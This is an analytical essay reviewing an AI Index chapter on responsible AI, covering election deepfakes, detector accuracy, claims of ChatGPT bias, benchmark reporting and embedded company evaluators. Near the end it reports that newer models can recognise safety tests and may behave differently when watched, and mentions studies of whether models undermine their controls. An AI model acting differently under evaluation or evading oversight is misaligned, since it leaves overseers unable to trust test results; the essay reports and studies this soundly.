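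Reuel said Progressive Slovakia lost to the party SMER by a slim margin, but the gap was about five percentage points (18% to 23%). She gave no evidence that the clip had changed votes. In a later analysis, *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), de Nadal and Jančárik rejected the simple story that a deepfake swung the election and pointed to conditions that had already made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation.

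Reuel's second example was CounterCloud, an experiment by a developer called Nea Paw. One AI model chose news articles to attack, and another wrote articles against them under an invented journalist's name. Other models added fake reader comments and posted replies on X. The system cost about $400. The experiment is good evidence that one person can automate both the writing and the spreading of propaganda, but Reuel did not report whether anybody believed it.

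She presented CounterCloud as an answer to people who play down the danger because AI helps to create false content but not to spread it. Yet she adapted her diagram of the system from an article by Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), *Misinformation Reloaded?*, who have broader reasons for thinking the fears overblown. They considered three ways in which AI might make misinformation worse:

- **More of it.** The internet already contains far more misinformation than people read. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot usually seek it out, so additional supply should have little effect.
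- **Better quality.** People who spread misinformation can already make it look convincing with ordinary editing tools, or by putting a false caption on a real photograph.
- **Personalised messages.** There is little evidence that tailoring political messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive.

CounterCloud mainly makes disinformation cheaper to produce, so it provides little evidence against this argument. The argument is weaker for a case like Slovakia, where a single clip appeared when the people it damaged could hardly respond.

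### Whether people and software can detect fakes

The chapter has stronger evidence that deepfakes are hard to detect. Li, Sun and Poskitt (2023) tested five automated detectors. Their accuracy ranged from 71% to 94% on the kind of data used to develop them, but only from 63% to 70% on unfamiliar collections of fakes. A detector used during an election would have to analyze unfamiliar fakes, so the lower figures are more relevant. However, all five dated from 2017 to 2019, so the results do not show how well newer detectors work.

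Detectors can also work better for some groups than others. Trinh and Liu (2021) found that accuracy differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between racial groups, with the worst results for dark-skinned faces.

People do not do much better. Mai and colleagues (2023) played audio clips to 529 listeners, who detected deepfakes 73% of the time. Training helped only slightly, and replaying the clips or taking more time did not help.

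Even 73% is less useful than it sounds if most clips are genuine. If ten of 1,000 political recordings were fake, and listeners judged both real and fake ones correctly 73% of the time, they would catch about seven fakes but also reject about 267 genuine recordings. This would help politicians who want to dismiss an embarrassing recording as AI-made, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Reuel described an Indian politician who said leaked recordings of him were fake, and experts could not establish with certainty whether they were.

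### What happened in the 2024 elections

About four billion people lived in countries with national elections in 2024, so the year was a good test of the chapter's warning. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases that WIRED magazine had collected from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate a candidate's speech. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI-made content was less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

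Both sources count only fakes that somebody noticed, and Meta has an interest in a low number. They also measure how common deepfakes were, not how they affected votes. Still, they make it unlikely that AI-made fakes flooded the 2024 elections. In the 2025 edition, Reuel was more cautious, writing that the impact of AI misinformation on elections "remains unclear".

### The claim that ChatGPT is politically biased

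The highlight on ChatGPT's political bias is based on one study, by Motoki and colleagues (2023). They asked ChatGPT how strongly it agreed with political statements, then asked it to answer the same questions as a Democrat, a Republican, and a radical version of each. If its ordinary answers resembled those it gave as a Democrat, they took this as a sign of bias. They made similar comparisons for British parties and found that ChatGPT leaned towards Labour.

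ChatGPT's ordinary answers closely matched its Democratic ones, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reuel also reported a "strong negative correlation" with both sets of Republican answers, but the accompanying chart shows correlations of −0.86 and −0.12, and the second is close to zero.

The method also depends on how accurately ChatGPT imitates each party's supporters. If its imitation of a Republican is exaggerated, its ordinary answers will look further from Republican views than they are.

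Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Liberal Bias?*, objected that the researchers had made the model choose an answer, which is not how most people use a chatbot. When they put the same kind of statements to GPT-4 in an ordinary conversation, it usually declined to give an opinion. The original study may have found a real leaning in the model, but it did not measure how often users encounter that leaning or whether it changes their views.

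## How was the finding received, and does it still hold?

Journalists repeated the finding but did little to test it. It still holds in the AI Index's later counts, with developers publishing far fewer results on shared responsible-AI benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. The remedy is more disputed. In 2024 Reuel wanted developers to agree on common benchmarks, but she has since become a prominent critic of the benchmarks themselves.

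### What the press added and left out

The Axios article *Responsible AI's yardstick mess*, published on 16 April 2024, led with the finding. In it, Nestor Maslej, the Index's editor in chief, said that standardisation was clearly lacking, "but we don't know why", and suggested that some developers might choose tests that make them look good. Reuel gave the same tentative explanation in the chapter, so Maslej's suggestion doesn't count as independent support.

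The table counted published results rather than tests run, but Axios also treated it as a measure of effort. It gave Meta "top marks" for using three benchmarks and wrote that developers' appetite for responsibility testing varied widely.

ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured* had the fullest account of the method. It named the five models and quoted the call for consensus on which benchmarks to use. VentureBeat covered the finding in one short passage and left out the table, so its readers could not tell that the finding was based on five models and five benchmarks. Neither article mentioned that the staff had excluded internal evaluations.

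Kevin Roose's New York Times column, *A.I. Has a Measurement Problem*, is mostly about capability tests. It uses the Index only once, quoting Maslej on the difficulty of comparing models' risks. Roose reported researchers' warnings that companies run MMLU in slightly different ways and that models may have seen the questions during training. Both problems also affect the capability results in the 2024 grid. None of the four articles included a response to the finding from the developers it criticised.

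*What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from the same institute, also links to the Index in a list of open problems that includes how to standardise benchmark reporting. Since Reuel wrote the chapter too, the brief is poor evidence that policymakers took up the finding.

### The 2025 and 2026 counts

For the 2025 edition, the Index's staff drew up a new list of nine responsible-AI benchmarks and checked seven models against it. They used the same list a year later. It includes BBQ for bias, SimpleQA for factual accuracy, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT for security.

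| Developer | Model in 2025 edition | Ticks (of 9) | Model in 2026 edition | Ticks (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | 6 | GPT-5.2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | Gemini 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 0 | Grok 4.1 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 0 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0 |
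| Mistral | – | – | Mistral 3 Large | 1 |
| Total | | 17 of 63 (27%) | | 5 of 63 (8%) |

The 2024 result of nine ticks in 25 cells (36%) isn't comparable with later results, because only BBQ stayed on the list of benchmarks. The apparent drop to 27% in 2025 could come entirely from the new choice of benchmarks.

The number of ticks fell from 17 to five partly because the grids covered different models. OpenAI had two models in the 2025 grid and one in the 2026 grid, which also added Mistral. If OpenAI counts once and Mistral is left out, the six remaining developers still went from 11 ticks to four. OpenAI accounts for five of those seven lost ticks, Google and DeepSeek lost one each, and Anthropic's number did not change. The grids are therefore better evidence that OpenAI changed what it published than that the whole industry published less.

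Ageing benchmarks may explain some of the rest. Between the two editions, the staff updated their list of capability benchmarks, replacing a 2024 mathematics contest with the 2025 one and adding harder tests such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but they left the responsible-AI list unchanged. A developer that had moved from SimpleQA to a newer test of factual accuracy would therefore lose a tick even if it published as many results as before.

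Even with a fresh list, capability reporting fell too, from 34 of 42 cells (81%) to 36 of 63 (57%). The gap between the two kinds of benchmark shrank slightly, from 54 percentage points to 49. Stanford HAI wrote in the 2026 edition that almost all frontier developers report results on capability benchmarks. That is generous, because Grok 4.1 has no ticks in either grid, and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large have three each for capabilities. The original finding still holds after all of these corrections, because 57% for capability benchmarks against 8% for responsible AI benchmarks is still a wide gap.

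Developers also test their models in other ways. Stanford HAI lists internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but notes that companies rarely disclose the results in a form outsiders can compare. OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Public evaluators such as Epoch and Artificial Analysis mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics, so they don't provide the missing safety comparisons.

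### Three attempts at a common test

Outsiders can also run the same test on many models without relying on developers' reports. The AI Index has covered three such efforts.

| Test | Who runs it | What it measures | Results in the AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Average score on five existing benchmarks | 0.84 to 0.98 for models released in 2025 |
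| AIR-Bench 2024 | The same centre hosts the results | Share of risky requests that a model refuses | 25% to 91% for models up to January 2025 |
| AILuminate 1.0 | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories, on five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent" | "Good" or "Very Good" for leading systems |

HELM Safety combines BBQ with tests of dangerous requests, hostile conversations and needless refusals. Stanford HAI reported that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and suggested that the tests may no longer distinguish the best models. But four of the 21 models from 2025 scored below 0.90, with Grok 4 lowest at 0.84. Small gaps near the top of the scale can also matter. If the distance from a perfect score roughly reflects how often a model fails, a model at 0.90 fails about five times as often as one at 0.98.

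Some differences in score are too small to show that one model is safer than another. In the 2025 edition, for example, Reuel called Claude 3.5 Sonnet the safest model on this benchmark because it scored 0.977 and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.976, but she gave no margin of error.

AIR-Bench takes its 314 specific risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its scores are much more spread out than HELM Safety's, but they are refusal rates, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. HELM Safety guards against this with XSTest, which also checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

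The two tests can also rank models in opposite orders, even though the same Stanford centre publishes both sets of results. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.95 on HELM Safety, ahead of Claude 3 Haiku with 0.88, but on AIR-Bench it refused only 45% of requests, compared with 83% for Claude 3 Haiku.

AILuminate covers hazards such as violent crime and child exploitation. MLCommons tested some systems with safety filters around the model and others without, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large were among those rated "Very Good" with filters, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-4 received the same grade without them.

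MLCommons has also released a trial version of a harder test, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards. Nearly every system scored lower under attack, some by a full grade or more. But MLCommons identified the models only by number because the test was still in development, so readers can't tell which company's safeguards hold up best.

### Why shared benchmarks might not be enough

Even if every developer reported every benchmark, the results would be only as good as the benchmarks. Reuel, Hardy and their co-authors scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, such as whether experts helped design the test and whether its code is available. At least two researchers from the team reviewed each benchmark. The sample included TruthfulQA, BOLD and BBQ, three of the five responsible-AI benchmarks in the 2024 grid.

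Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run scripts for reproducing their original results. Most also gave users no way to tell a real difference between two models from random variation. Although MMLU is the best-known shared capability test, it had the lowest usability score, 5.0 out of 15. That score covers code, documentation and maintenance, so it doesn't mean the questions are bad.

Even a well-made test may not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what it is meant to measure. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) gave the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic had presented Claude Opus 4.5's 87% on GPQA as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". Reuel objected that the questions cover only three fields and do not necessarily require reasoning. She advised against taking benchmark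 scores at face value. Her advice matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risks.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, make a broader case against relying on fixed question sets. In their example of misinformation, a benchmark can check whether a model's statements are true, but experiments with people are needed to learn whether they believe them, and a study of the platforms involved is needed to learn how the statements spread. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

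Fairness is especially hard to reduce to one score. Stanford HAI points out that a measure suited to a hiring tool may not work for medical diagnosis. A model can also do well on one aspect of responsible AI and badly on another. Stanford HAI describes Cecchini and colleagues' comparison of 11 models. GPT-4 led on robustness and accuracy, but Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B, which had no responsible-AI results in the 2024 grid, did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxic output.

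Models may also behave differently during tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognise a test. A model that does so may give the answers its evaluators expect. Monitoring models in everyday use could reveal the difference, but it is becoming harder. UK government researchers tested models before release and reported in the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

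If some models recognise a benchmark more often than others and behave better when they do, the scores will misrank them, though a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. The article recommends an expiry date for every major evaluation framework and several separate measures in place of a single score.

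These are good reasons to improve common tests, but common tests are still needed. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots is easier to manipulate needs results for both under the same conditions, which detailed private studies of each would not provide. Stanford HAI also considers it easier to standardise tests of whether a model refuses unsafe requests and resists attacks than tests of fairness.

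Weidinger and colleagues, too, would keep shared tests, but they want researchers to continue revising them to reflect how people use AI. For instance, if programmers often misunderstand working code written by AI, a coding benchmark should test whether people can read the code as well as whether it runs. They also want better-funded public institutions for testing. Running HELM, a broader set of tests from the Stanford centre that made HELM Safety, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

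### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. This access could reveal what public benchmarks miss, including the results of internal evaluations.

Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with Accenture, Stanford's partner in the 2024 company survey.

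Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, remove evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions against it.

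OpenAI named four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their assignments:

- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, as explained in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work.

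In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that this was much less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

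The lack of standards causes the same problem as in 2024. Transluce and Apollo are examining different things at OpenAI, and METR's November report on Anthropic covers another subject, so readers cannot use their work to rank the two companies' models. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR is best placed to offer both because it works inside Anthropic and OpenAI and could ask the same questions at each. To publish a comparison, it would need similar access at both companies and permission to release the same kinds of evidence.
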